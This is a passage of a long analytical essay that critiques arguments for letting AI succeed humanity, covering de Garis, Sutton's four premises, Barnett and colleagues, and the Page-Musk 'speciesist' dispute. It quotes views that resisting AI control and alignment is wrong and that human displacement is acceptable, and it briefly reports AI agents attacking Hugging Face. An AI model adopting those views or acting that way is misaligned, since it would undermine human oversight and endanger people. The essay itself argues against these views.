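De Garis regarded the established religions as superstition, but he still felt what he called the religious impulse, which grew stronger as he got older and his friends died. His second wife died of lung cancer about a year before he wrote the book. He was deeply moved when it occurred to him that building artilects could be a "scientist's religion", and he writes that the prospect "fills me with a sense of religious awe". He also wanted to leave a mark after his death, as he thought the pharaohs had, and said an artilect would be "a magnificent pyramid". He had more ordinary ambitions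 too, and began to see himself as "Mr. Brain Builder" when he first thought of joining his networks together.

De Garis was just as open about his dread. He would lie awake thinking about the grandeur of artilects, then fall asleep and wake in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they killed his descendants. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he asked himself whether his work would make him a worse monster than Hitler. He said human extinction could be "the worst calamity in human history", but he thought never building artilects would be "an even greater tragedy", so he continued his work.

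This matters for the hypothesis about builders set out at the start, that a cosmic role makes the loss of humanity look like a legacy and therefore acceptable. Moravec fits it, since he wouldn't even call our disappearance a demise. De Garis mostly skips the legacy step. He thinks his grandchildren will probably die horribly and that the machines are worth it, and he doesn't tell himself that his grandchildren will live on in them.

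A sense of cosmic importance can therefore keep a builder from seeing the harm his work would do, or lead him to accept harm he sees clearly. In the first case, showing him what would happen to people might make him stop. De Garis had pictured it in more detail than almost anyone and kept building, so to change his mind, someone would have to persuade him that artilects are worth less than he thought.

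His reasons for valuing them so highly are not very good. He thinks his strongest is the "big picture" argument, that humans are insignificant in a universe of billions of galaxies, which "wouldn't give a damn" if we disappeared. This argument makes the loss look small, so he isn't a pure case of outweighing, though the nightmares suggest that it never worked very well on him. But the universe wouldn't give a damn about artilects either, and even one the size of an asteroid would be tiny compared with a galaxy, so if being small and unnoticed makes humans unimportant, it does the same to anything we could build.

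He also tells a story about an alien who visited the Earth three billion years ago and altered all the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger, which meant no plants, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis thinks this would have been a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", and that refusing to build artilects would be a tragedy of the same kind. But eating a bacterium presumably wrongs nobody, because bacteria aren't conscious. Killing a person wrongs that person, even if something much cleverer exists or could exist. One can agree that the alien did something terrible without agreeing that anyone may kill billions of people to avoid a similar loss.

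De Garis says Cosmists count one artilect as "worth" a trillion trillion humans. He doesn't derive this figure, and the only similar quantities he offers are comparisons of processing speed. Speed gives strange results as a measure of worth. The fastest supercomputers now do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so by his figure for the brain each would already be worth over a hundred people, yet nobody would let a hundred people die to save one. An artilect's worth would depend on whether it had experiences, and how good they were. He assumes that artilects would be conscious because brains are, which is a reasonable guess about a close copy of a brain but a poor one about an asteroid-sized machine that keeps redesigning itself.

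### Was he only trying to warn people?

De Garis could reply that he meant the book as a warning. He says he wrote it so that humanity could stop the Cosmists if it wanted to, and that a complete Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with his work. "Publicly I'm Terran", he writes, and "privately I'm Cosmist". He deserves some credit for warning people, since those who would rather nobody discussed the risks of their work behave worse. He also doesn't quite meet Critch's definition of a successionist, because he accepts a risk of extinction but doesn't say it is certain.

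Although de Garis wanted to warn people, he says that his "ultimate goal" is for at least part of humanity to go Cosmist and succeed in building godlike artilects, which makes him a successionist in the wider sense. He admits that he chose the names of the two camps to favour the Cosmists. He also knew how to get attention. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European media for men's liberation, which taught him that he could sell an ideology, and by 2001 he had helped found a film company called Artilect Productions. His dread may have been completely sincere, but it was also good publicity, and nearly all the evidence that he felt it comes from his own account.

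De Garis didn't expect to make the sacrifice himself, because he thought he would die peacefully in the 2030s or 2040s, before anyone could build a true artilect. He argued that it was premature to stop research, since useful robots would come first and humanity could decide later whether to go further. He could therefore enjoy the work and leave the terrible decision to his grandchildren's generation.

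The plan to decide later also conflicts with the rest of de Garis's forecast. In 2001 he expected the artificial brain industry to be worth about a trillion dollars a year within twenty years. Millions of people would depend on it for their living, its bosses would have enormous egos and every reason to be Cosmists, and neither the United States nor China would dare let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons. He concluded that stopping would be almost impossible. So he wanted humanity to decide when, by his own account, it would be least able to say no. If it did say no, he expected the Cosmists to keep trying until they won.

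## Machines as the next stage of the universe: Sutton's case for succession

De Garis believed money and military rivalry would make artilects almost impossible to stop, and the prospect gave him nightmares. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, also expects intelligent machines to come whatever anyone wants, but he tells people to be proud of them. He has contributed far more to AI than de Garis, having helped found modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, rather than by instruction, which actions bring more of a numerical reward. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* calls the technique vital for training the models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. For their work on it, Sutton and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize.

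Sutton is also known for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay arguing that programs that learn for themselves with enormous computing power eventually outperform programs that rely on knowledge researchers have built in. So the minds he hopes for would rely as little as possible on what humans already know.

Sutton has argued publicly for succession for several years. Amii, the Alberta research institute where he is chief scientific adviser, summarises his 2022 keynote as a call to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". In a 2023 talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession", he said that we should not fear or resist succession but "embrace it and prepare for it". *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes this as a "particularly egregious example" of what it calls AI collaborationism. The label likens him to someone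 who helps an occupying army. That would be fair if the machines were enemies, but Sutton denies that they are.

### The four premises

Sutton set out his argument most clearly in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, published with a transcript. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view that dominates, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
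2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is "sort of inevitable". He called the four premises "clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with all of them. Sutton had presented the same four as tenets of "realistic AI prognostication" in a speech in Shanghai earlier that month, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

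The first premise is true today, but countries can agree on one issue without sharing a view of how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and every country has since agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An agreement to limit AI might be easier to police than most, as long as the strongest models need huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make.

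Sutton's own work could change that. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed announced a new company, Oak Lab, whose long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If anyone could run a superintelligence on so little power, a treaty couldn't do much to prevent it.

Sutton also campaigns to keep the first premise true. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he told an audience in Singapore, "We just have to resist the calls for centralised control." There would be no need to resist those calls if humanity really couldn't control AI.

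The second premise is hard to deny because it includes the word "eventually" and, like de Garis's argument from the fertilised egg, gives no date. Sutton is quite cautious about the timing. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* gives his odds of something like AGI as one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. In July 2026 he said AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years, according to Hu's (2026) report from Shanghai, *AI要像婴儿般自主进化* ("AI must evolve by itself, like an infant").

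His proposal for getting there is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent notices features of its world and turns each into a problem to solve, much as a baby works out how to make a toy repeat a sound. It learns a skill, called an option, for solving each problem. It then learns what tends to happen when it uses each skill, and plans with that knowledge. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he admitted "we don't have it yet" and could show no large-scale examples. One obstacle is that neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn new things.

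Sutton regards large language models as a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. His argument for succession doesn't depend on this view. If language models reach human level first, human-level machines will arrive sooner, though researchers will have built intelligence without understanding how it works.

The third premise mostly requires that something could be more intelligent than the human brain, and there is little reason to doubt that. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, would lose every game to its successor AlphaZero. But whether researchers "won't stop" at human level also depends on what people choose to do. They will go further if it is profitable and nobody prevents them, so the third premise depends heavily on the first.

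### Do the cleverest always end up in charge?

The usual argument for the fourth premise compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much stronger than we are, but their survival depends on what we decide, mainly because we are more intelligent. A single unarmed person, however, could not control a chimpanzee. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) repeats the argument but adds that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, rather than unaided individuals.

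The most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were some of the cleverest people alive, but politicians and generals decided what to do with it. When dozens of scientists on the project petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, their petition made no difference.

This is less comforting than it sounds, because superintelligences could also form groups and invent technology, and the gap between them and us might be far wider than the gap between a physicist and a president. Companies would also have good commercial reasons to let them make decisions. The premise is believable as a tendency, but succession would require superintelligences to gain nearly all resources and power, which is very different from gaining some.

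Sutton sometimes sounds less sure that intelligence leads to dominance. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto between Sutton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president. Agüera y Arcas said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

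The historical claim is wrong. The moas of New Zealand, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first people arriving. The settlers had no hostility toward the moas but hunted them for food. Sutton could still say that AI will gain power peacefully, as a good company gets rich from willing customers. That would be much better than extinction, but humans would still have less power.

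### How inevitable is it?

Suppose we give each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

These numbers are only illustrative, and someone could reasonably choose higher ones. But being 99% sure of all four requires being about 99.75% sure of each, which is a lot of confidence for a forecast of world politics.

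Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because none of them establishes whose purposes the machines will serve. A fund manager may understand money far better than his clients and control billions of it, but the money is still theirs and they can usually take it back. If superintelligences reliably managed most of the world's resources on humanity's behalf, humans would still be in control in the sense that matters. Sutton needs a further premise, that such an arrangement can't last. This may well be true, since nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence loyal, but it is one of the main disputes in AI safety.

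The conclusion also covers two very different futures. Turing Post quotes Sutton as saying that technologically enhanced humans would be our successors first, and AIs after them. Including enhanced humans makes his forecast more likely to come true but less informative. Suppose that in 2150 everyone has a brain chip that makes them much cleverer, but they still remember their childhoods and love their children. Sutton's forecast would have come true, but most people would say that humanity was still in charge. (De Garis would disagree if the chip did nearly all the thinking.) The forecast would also come true if autonomous machines ran everything and no human had any say. Sutton's premises give no reason to expect one future rather than the other.

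Sutton's argument leaves open what happens to ordinary people. Humans are displaced in the sense that they lose control, which neither implies nor rules out that anyone dies. He told Patel that succession could have good, less good or bad outcomes.

The argument also includes no date for succession. Even if succession were certain to happen within ten thousand years, people alive today could still delay it beyond their grandchildren's lifetimes. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long essay against building superintelligence, says superintelligence is approaching rapidly but is "far from inevitable". Taken literally, this contradicts Sutton, but the essay is mainly about whether to continue on the present path. Someone can think this path is optional and still suspect that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence.

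### Dust, planets, life and design

Sutton has a separate argument for being glad about succession. He asked Patel to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". He then described four great stages: dust collects into stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to entities they have designed.

Sutton distinguishes the last two stages by whether intelligent beings are replicated or designed. Plants, animals and people are replicators. We can make new intelligent beings by having children, but we do it without understanding how intelligence works. He expects us to understand the intelligence we design, so that we can change it in different ways and much faster. He predicts that the designed minds will then design others, until replication may no longer be necessary. He thinks we should be proud to be bringing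 this about, and BetaKit reports him saying that making such machines is part of humanity's role in the universe.

His own research fits this description poorly, because the machines he hopes to build would be only partly designed. At MIT he said that the core of an AI might come to about five pages of code, with the agent working out everything else for itself. Its designers would understand those five pages, but the mind that grew out of them could be as hard to understand as de Garis's evolved networks.

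The list of stages also doesn't show that later stages are better. If they were, the universe would be better after all the stars had burnt out than it is now. A universe of stars is no better for anybody than a universe of dust, because nobody exists in either. As with artilects, it matters whether a being has experiences, not whether someone designed it.

If the stages do form a pattern, it is encouraging for humans, because no stage so far has replaced the one before. Planets still orbit stars, and life still needs both. If the pattern continued, designed minds would exist alongside living things rather than succeed them.

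The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" before Sutton did, though Sutton may not have had him in mind. Sidgwick wrote that, from this point of view, the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. If machines have interests, this principle gives those interests full weight, but it gives the same weight to the interests of about eight billion humans, so anyone who accepts it cannot dismiss them as merely human-centric.

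*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) accuses Sutton and several others of confusing evolution with goodness, and of arguing that we should welcome whatever evolution is tending towards. It quotes Sutton as saying that superhuman AI will be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". The charge isn't entirely fair to Sutton's position in the Patel interview, where he separates his forecast from the question of how to feel about it, but it is fairer to his shorter statements. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) says that we can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" we should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. In Singapore he called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

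Moravec drew advice from a forecast in the same way, and the inference fails here too. A man whose doctor tells him his illness will certainly kill him has reason to be brave but not to be pleased. Some psychological experiments suggest that people come to like an outcome more once it seems certain, which would make their liking weaker evidence that the outcome is good. Pride is a stranger response than courage, because we are usually proud of things we made happen. If someone was bound to build these machines anyway, each builder deserves only a small part of the credit. Builders who say they can't be blamed because the machines would have been built without them have to give up most of the pride for the same reason.

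Sutton wants real credit for helping to understand intelligence. In a 2022 talk abstract, he calls a true understanding of intelligence the greatest scientific prize in human history and speaks of sharing in its "glory". The Korean blogger fishpoint reprints the abstract in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존* ("Professor Richard Sutton on coexistence with AI"). This cosmic role might make replacement easier to accept. But he wanted the prize as a scientist, and many scientists would want it without any theory of the universe. He told his audience in Edmonton that he spends his days programming and that philosophy is only a hobby, so the theory may have followed the work.

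Sutton's attitude to the machines also depends on whether we count them as family. He told Patel that we can call AIs our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or say that they are not us and be horrified, and that it "feels to me like a choice". He found this odd because people feel so strongly about it. He is more candid here than Moravec, who treated it as more or less a fact that the machines are our children. But if kinship is a choice, it can't also be a reason to think that succession will go well, because choosing to regard AIs as our offspring doesn't make them any less likely to harm us.

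### Nazis, Bolsheviks and well-brought-up children

Patel accepted the forecast but doubted that it should make anyone comfortable. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that if we learnt the next generation would be Nazis, we should be very worried about handing power to them. So we could decide that AIs belong to the human family and still have reason to worry about handing them power.

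Sutton replied that most of humanity has never had much influence over what happens, such as who controls atom bombs or nation states. A 2024 interview with him in The Trajectory, Faggella's series on worthy successors, is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton's point is partly true, but Patel was worried about who would get control, not about humanity losing it. A farmer in 1930s Poland had no influence over the German government, but who ran it still mattered enormously to him.

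People with little power also have more leverage than Sutton allows. Governments depend on their labor, taxes and military service, and so have to keep them reasonably content. A government that could get all three from machines would have much less reason to care what ordinary people wanted.

Sutton added that people's feelings about change depend on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel answered with the example of the Russian Revolution. Someone in Russia in the 1900s, he argued, could have seen that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

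Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to it because we were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants, since others want different things and conflict follows. He suggested concentrating on our families and other local goals, which we have more control over. This is sensible advice for most people, but odd coming from someone trying to build a superintelligence, because few projects would impose more on everyone else's future. Asking him to wait is a much smaller imposition.

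Patel then suggested treating AI as we treat children. Parents shouldn't plan their son's whole career, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were universal values we could all agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop anyone from giving children a good education.

Sutton seems to agree with Patel more than this exchange suggests. In another 2025 interview, IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い* ("The man who taught AI to learn says human-level intelligence is closer than you think"), he says that if we show children compassion, fairness and cooperation, they will make these values their own, and that AI could learn in the same way. He objects to imposing values by strict rules.

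But it isn't clear how Sutton's kind of AI would learn this way. He told Patel that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning, and that the imitation in human culture is a small addition to trial and error. An agent that learns only from reward will be kind if kindness brings it reward. It won't have a child's inborn emotions unless someone builds them in, which would go against the bitter lesson.

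Near the end of the conversation Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because something that will happen whatever people want is not voluntary for humanity as a whole, although individuals might still choose how to live with it. *Keep the Future Human* says that overwhelming majorities of the public, when asked, don't want AI that is smarter than humans and replaces them, which is surely relevant if their consent matters.

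Sutton could say that "voluntary" means only that nobody forces anyone. Researchers may build what they like, others needn't use it, and a government that stops the researchers is the one using force. This principle works for most inventions, because people who dislike them can usually leave them alone. But if the fourth premise is true, the principle has the same flaw as Moravec's appeal to people's choices about housecleaning robots, because the machines would also gain power over people who never chose them.

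### Decentralised cooperation

Sutton bases his politics on a contrast between central control and decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals deal with each other because both sides gain. He sees limits on computing power, letters calling for a pause, and attempts to align AI with people's goals as forms of central control. He thinks the arguments for them are "eerily similar" to those for controlling people through speech restrictions, tariffs and sanctions, and that fear drives both. In Singapore he said that cooperation is "the source of all that is good in the world", though in Edmonton he admitted that humans often "suck" at it.

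Sutton is right to worry about who would control AI. A government or company that controlled the only superintelligence might become impossible to remove from power. Restrictions in the name of safety could also help the biggest companies keep out everyone else. He has acted on this worry by co-founding the Openmind Research Institute, which makes all its research freely available so that no country can dominate it.

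Sutton opposes permanent control of AI partly on moral grounds. At the Toronto discussion, he said it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that in some settings it might be fitting to regard them as citizens instead of tools. He made exceptions for some systems, such as self-driving vehicles.

Citizenship would be difficult to arrange, however, because AIs, unlike humans, could copy themselves. An AI that wanted to win an election might make ten million copies the week before. Sutton told Patel that an AI might also send out copies of itself to learn things and then read the results back into its own mind. But the returning copy could carry viruses or hidden goals, and "you can lose your mind this way". He expects this to become a major security problem. This seems a reasonable fear for an AI, and humans who are about to let much cleverer minds into their governments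 and companies could reasonably fear something similar.

Sutton would rather make AI safe by changing the world around it than by changing the AI itself. He told his Singapore audience that people brought up where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate, and that he wants a world in which AI sees cooperation as natural. This approach works well between parties who need each other. A baker and a customer can cooperate without sharing any values, because each has something the other wants and can go elsewhere.

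The fourth premise implies that this condition will eventually fail. If the most intelligent things end up with most of the resources and power, humans will at some point have little to offer them and no way to punish them for breaking a promise. Cooperation would then continue only if the machines cared about us for our own sake. The purpose of alignment is to make sure that they do, but Sutton lists alignment among the forms of control we should resist. It is difficult to see how he can hold the fourth premise and still expect self-interest to sustain cooperation for long.

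### Can developers stop?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a bolder claim about inevitability and give more historical evidence for it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Two of them left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, for Mechanize. Fortune quotes the head of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor for the move.

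Their essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but they can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. The essay's main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish and the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

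The pairs of inventors show that no single inventor was necessary, which suggests that resigning won't stop AI, since someone else will take the job. But almost nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so these cases are weak evidence about whether people can hold back something that frightens them. The Aztecs are also a mixed example. They put wheels on small figurines but not on carts, and they had no steel. Their differences from the Spanish mattered a good deal when the two met.

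Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held back some technologies. They say this happened with nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and with human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the proper test is a technology with unique and immediate benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to prevent it. This is probably their best example, but the evidence from it is mixed. Nobody has abolished nuclear weapons, yet most of the countries that could build them have chosen not to. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it now, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them.

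Barnett and colleagues call the automation of practically all jobs inevitable, but that is not the same as succession, because people without jobs could still own the machines and vote on what to do with them. They also think automation is good for ordinary human reasons, such as cures for disease, longer lives and less pain, and don't ask anyone to take the universe's side. If they rely on inevitability to persuade people, they are open to the same objection as Sutton, but most of their case for welcoming automation would stand without that claim.

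Events in 2026 have made it harder to say that developers can't stop. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused the training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

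These pauses fit the picture of a stream with barriers in it, since they were short or came with a promise to resume, and a company that stops by choice is free to start again. Evidence from the same year also suggests that competition makes stopping harder. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and the new policy no longer commits it to pausing when it has no significant lead over its rivals. This illustrates Sutton's first premise. But a company that would stop if its rivals did is different from one that can't stop at all, and an agreement among the few leading companies might be enough to change what each of them does.

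If succession can go well or badly, as Sutton says it can, the length of a delay matters a great deal. Thirty years would cover the working lives of most people now in AI and give them time to find out whether they can make such machines safe. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can change the timing. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if a few more engineers would bring it forward. That implies it would also be delayed if fewer engineers took part.

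## Preference for humans as a prejudice: the reported exchange between Page and Musk

Sutton tells people who dread succession that it is coming anyway and that they should be proud of it. Google co-founder Larry Page was reportedly harsher with Elon Musk, calling him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species, when Musk worried that AI might destroy humanity. Musk has told the story many times, and in the version he gave a jury in 2026, Page also said that human extinction would be fine. There is good evidence that Page used the word, but much weaker evidence that he would accept extinction.

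### The argument by the pool

The best account is in *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), who was there. He dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party Musk gave in Napa Valley. Over dinner, Tegmark and Page discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought was a distraction. Later that night Page and Musk began a long debate about AI, and the group of guests around them kept growing into the early hours.

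According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He wanted life to spread through the galaxy, which he thought only digital life could do. He believed the outcome would almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He worried mainly that paranoia about AI would delay all this or lead to a military takeover of the technology. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist" (accounts spell it differently), which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon, not carbon.

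Tegmark is not quite neutral, because he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Musk had pledged money for its research programme that January. But he published his account years before anyone sued over OpenAI, and he clearly likes Page, who had ordered a children's book on his recommendation earlier at the party. Tegmark summarises most of the argument, and the insult is the only part of Page's case that he quotes directly.

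For their New York Times article *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed two people who had been at the party. The article also dates the party to July 2015 and says it was for Musk's 44th birthday. More than 30 guests were there, and some gathered round a fire pit by the pool to listen to Page, who has a vocal cord ailment and spoke in a whisper. In this account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. The article doesn't name the two guests, so one of them may have been Tegmark.

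Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson gives a different account in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an extract from the biography. He sets the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013 and names no witness. In this account, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, which Page finds sentimental. Page asks why consciousness in a machine, if it were possible, would not be just as valuable. He then calls Musk a "specist", and Musk answers that yes, he is pro-human.

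The date affects what the quarrel can explain. If it happened in 2013, it came before Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind and helps explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. If it happened in 2015, it came more than a year after the sale and a few weeks before a dinner with Sam Altman that led to the founding of OpenAI. The evidence for 2015 is better, because Tegmark gives the exact day and the Times gives the same month. But Isaacson describes Musk raising the subject almost obsessively during late-night talks at Page's house, so they may well have had much the same argument more than once.

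### Would extinction be "fine"?

In interviews in 2023, Musk mostly accused Page of carelessness. He told CNBC that Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger, and told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page wanted something like a "digital god" as soon as possible (Thier, 2023, *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*). He cheerfully accepted the insult when it came up, saying, "Yes, I'm a specist, okay. You got me," according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

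The more serious claim comes from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. On 28 April 2026 he told the story under oath, for the first time according to TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*. In testimony quoted by The Indian Express, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he told Page this was insane, and Page then called him a speciesist.

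Tegmark, the Times and Isaacson all leave that answer out, but this doesn't make Musk's account false. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk spoke of a meeting with Page in 2015, which may have been private, and a man arguing late at night may say something more extreme than he believes. Still, Musk is the only source for the answer, and it differs from what Tegmark heard. Someone almost certain that free digital minds will turn out well may be naive about the danger without being indifferent to extinction.

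In 2014, Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal. This suggests that Page did care whether humanity survived, though he may just have been speaking generously about a friend. None of these accounts includes a reply from Page, and he seems never to have answered the story in public.

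Musk had good reasons to tell the strongest version of the story. His case depended on OpenAI having started as a charity, and he told the jury that it existed because Page had called him a speciesist and he wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google. He was asking for about $150 billion in damages, and he had a competing for-profit AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, accused him of "sour grapes". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt also implied Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). As a defendant, Altman had his own reasons to make Musk look bad.

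The friendship may have ended for a more ordinary reason than philosophy. The Times quotes Musk calling the insult "the last straw", but he testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk hired Ilya Sutskever, a star researcher, away from Google.

Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* describes Musk as monotone for most of his testimony and most animated when he talked about Page. The memory may still have upset him, or he may have known it was his best story. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Because the verdict rested on timing, it isn't evidence either way about what Page said.

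If Tegmark's account is right, Page was a successionist in the wide sense, since he wanted digital life to be the next step in evolution and didn't want humans to control it. Believing that he would accept people being killed along the way requires trusting Musk.

### What speciesism is

The British psychologist Richard Ryder, who had once experimented on animals himself, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in a leaflet against such experiments that he distributed in Oxford. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He defined speciesism as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species, and compared it to racism and sexism.

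Singer's alternative is the equal consideration of interests, which means giving the same weight to similar interests no matter whose they are. It doesn't mean treating everyone alike. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote doesn't wrong it. Slapping a baby is worse than slapping a horse equally hard, because it hurts the baby more. But a blow hard enough to hurt the horse as much would be just as bad, other things being equal. A stone has no interests, so nobody can treat it unfairly.

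This extends easily to machines. If a program could suffer as a dog does, running on chips would be no better an excuse for tormenting it than having fur is for tormenting a dog. Page is right about that much. But a machine must have interests before anyone can be prejudiced against it, and on most views only a being with experiences has any. This makes his remark about consciousness awkward. He may have meant only that a machine needn't be conscious to be powerful. That is true, and Tegmark says much the same about the danger from AI, but whether Musk was being a bigot still depends a great deal on whether the machine is conscious.

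### From equal treatment to replacement

Suppose that digital minds do have interests. A forty-year-old woman wants to live another forty years, and a digital mind wants to keep running for just as long. Under equal consideration, neither wish counts for less because it belongs to a human or a machine. If it would be wrong to delete the machine to free up memory, it would also be wrong to kill the woman to free up land. Anyone who wants to replace her therefore needs a premise beyond equal consideration.

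One candidate is that the machines' interests are greater, either because each machine has a richer life or because there are so many of them. Suppose the land and electricity that support a town of 10,000 people could instead run a million digital minds with lives just as good. If we only add up interests, the machines' outweigh the town's by a hundred to one, so the machines should replace the town. This argument isn't silly, since utilitarians such as Singer do add up interests.

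But the argument depends on adding up happiness, and it would work just as well among humans. A hundred million happy people could use it to justify clearing 10,000 others out of a valley they wanted for a reservoir, and killing them if necessary. Most people who oppose racism would be appalled by this and don't think opposing racism commits them to it. They can say that every person has a right to life that a larger total of happiness doesn't override. Someone can say the same about humans and machines without preferring either. A consistent utilitarian may accept the conclusion in both cases, but then has to defend utilitarianism, and calling other people speciesists doesn't do that.

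The other candidate is that beings are replaceable, so that killing one does no harm overall if an equally happy one takes its place. Singer discussed this idea in *Practical Ethics* (1979) in connection with farm animals. If a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and raises another just as contented, he has perhaps not made the world any worse. Singer denied that this applied to beings who are aware of themselves and have plans for the future. If a man dies halfway through writing a novel, somebody else's finished novel doesn't make up for it. Singer later moved to a form of utilitarianism that makes this exemption harder to defend, so his work may not reliably support it.

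But replaceability would be a strange premise for a friend of digital minds. If people with plans are replaceable, so are machines with plans, and a company could justifiably delete any AI as long as the next version was equally happy. Anyone who holds that self-aware machines are not replaceable has to accept the same about humans.

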